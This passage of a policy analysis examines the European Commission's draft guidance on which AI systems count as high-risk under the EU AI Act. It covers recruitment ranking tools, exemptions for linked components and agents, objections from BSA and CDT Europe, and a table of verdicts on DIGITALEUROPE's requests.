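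The company then adds a function that ranks the applicants by suitability. Evaluating candidates is also a listed use, and under paragraph 254 it is enough that the output appreciably influences the hiring process. Conditions (a) and (d) no longer apply, because the tool now scores people and assesses individual cases. Predicting suitability from personal data is profiling, which would by itself rule out every exemption. The tool is therefore high-risk, even if a recruiter can overrule each ranking.

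Many products fall between these two. BSA wants condition (a) to cover a tool that checks whether applicants have the required experience, if a recruiter has set the criteria and reviews the results. The Commission already exempts a tool that checks applicants' bar membership against an official register. Membership can be confirmed from the register, but deciding whether past jobs amount to relevant experience often takes judgement. BSA's exemption would be easier to defend if it were limited to facts that need no interpretation.

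The Centre for Democracy and Technology Europe, a digital rights group, also criticised the Commission's examples, warning that several could lead to inconsistent application of the Act, according to CADE's *CDT Europe calls for revisions to the European Commission’s draft guidance*. In the recruitment chapter, the Commission exempts a tool that organises CVs in a database for recruiters to search, but classifies as high-risk a tool that searches CV databases by a recruiter's criteria and produces a shortlist. A company that keeps improving the first tool's search function could end up with the second, and the Commission does not say where the exemption ends.

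### Linked components and agents

If the company sells the file sorter and the ranking function as one package, the Commission treats them as a single system. Under paragraph 75, the components lose their exemptions when the combined system influences key aspects of decisions in a high-risk use. This stops a provider from avoiding the rules by splitting a high-risk product into harmless-looking parts. The same applies to coordinated AI agents whose linked actions together serve an intended high-risk purpose.

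A procedural or preparatory component can keep its exemption under paragraph 76 if it is "genuinely separable" and does not structure or feed outputs that materially influence an individual case. A sorter that only files documents for a recruiter might qualify, but the company will find the exemption much harder to claim if the sorter also prepares the text that the ranking function uses to calculate its scores.

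BSA objects that if another business buys the sorter and builds it into its own ranking product, the sorter's developer might face high-risk duties because of a decision it did not make and may not know about. BSA argues that Article 25 already assigns responsibility to the company that puts a low-risk system to a high-risk use.

This is BSA's strongest objection. Paragraph 75 covers only components configured for a listed use, which fits the case of a provider that splits up its own product. Paragraph 90 lacks that limit and removes the exemption from any system that forms part of a complex system with material influence on a high-risk decision, whoever put the parts together. Read literally, it also removes the exemption from any part of an agentic system, even if the agent has no high-risk purpose. The Commission could fix this by repeating the purpose requirement from paragraph 75 and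 making the company that assembles the system responsible for it.

### Verdict on DIGITALEUROPE's requests

The 2024 Act had settled several of the 2023 requests before the consultation opened.

| Request | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Make systems high-risk only if they pose a significant risk and materially influence decisions (2023) | Partly accepted | Material influence matters for the exemptions, but the draft allows no separate risk assessment |
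| Let providers document an exemption instead of notifying authorities for review (2023) | Mostly accepted | The Act has no three-month objection procedure, but it added registration |
| Abolish registration and the databases (2025) | Refused | Registration remains, with less information required for exempted systems |
| Do not treat every general-purpose system as high-risk (2023) | Partly accepted | Providers can avoid the class, but only by excluding high-risk uses consistently |
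| Place the main duties for general-purpose systems on deployers (2023) | Partly accepted | Duties pass to a deployer that changes the purpose of a system that was not already high-risk |
| Treat fraud scoring as less risky than credit scoring (2023) | Accepted | Annex III excludes financial fraud detection from the credit-scoring entry |
| Keep election influence and recommender systems off the list (2023) | Partly accepted | Annex III lists only AI meant to influence elections |
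| Regulate emotion recognition as high-risk instead of banning it broadly (2023) | Partly accepted | The ban covers work and education, with medical and safety exceptions |
| Keep the exemption for one-to-one verification (2023) | Accepted | Annex III excludes it from remote biometric identification |
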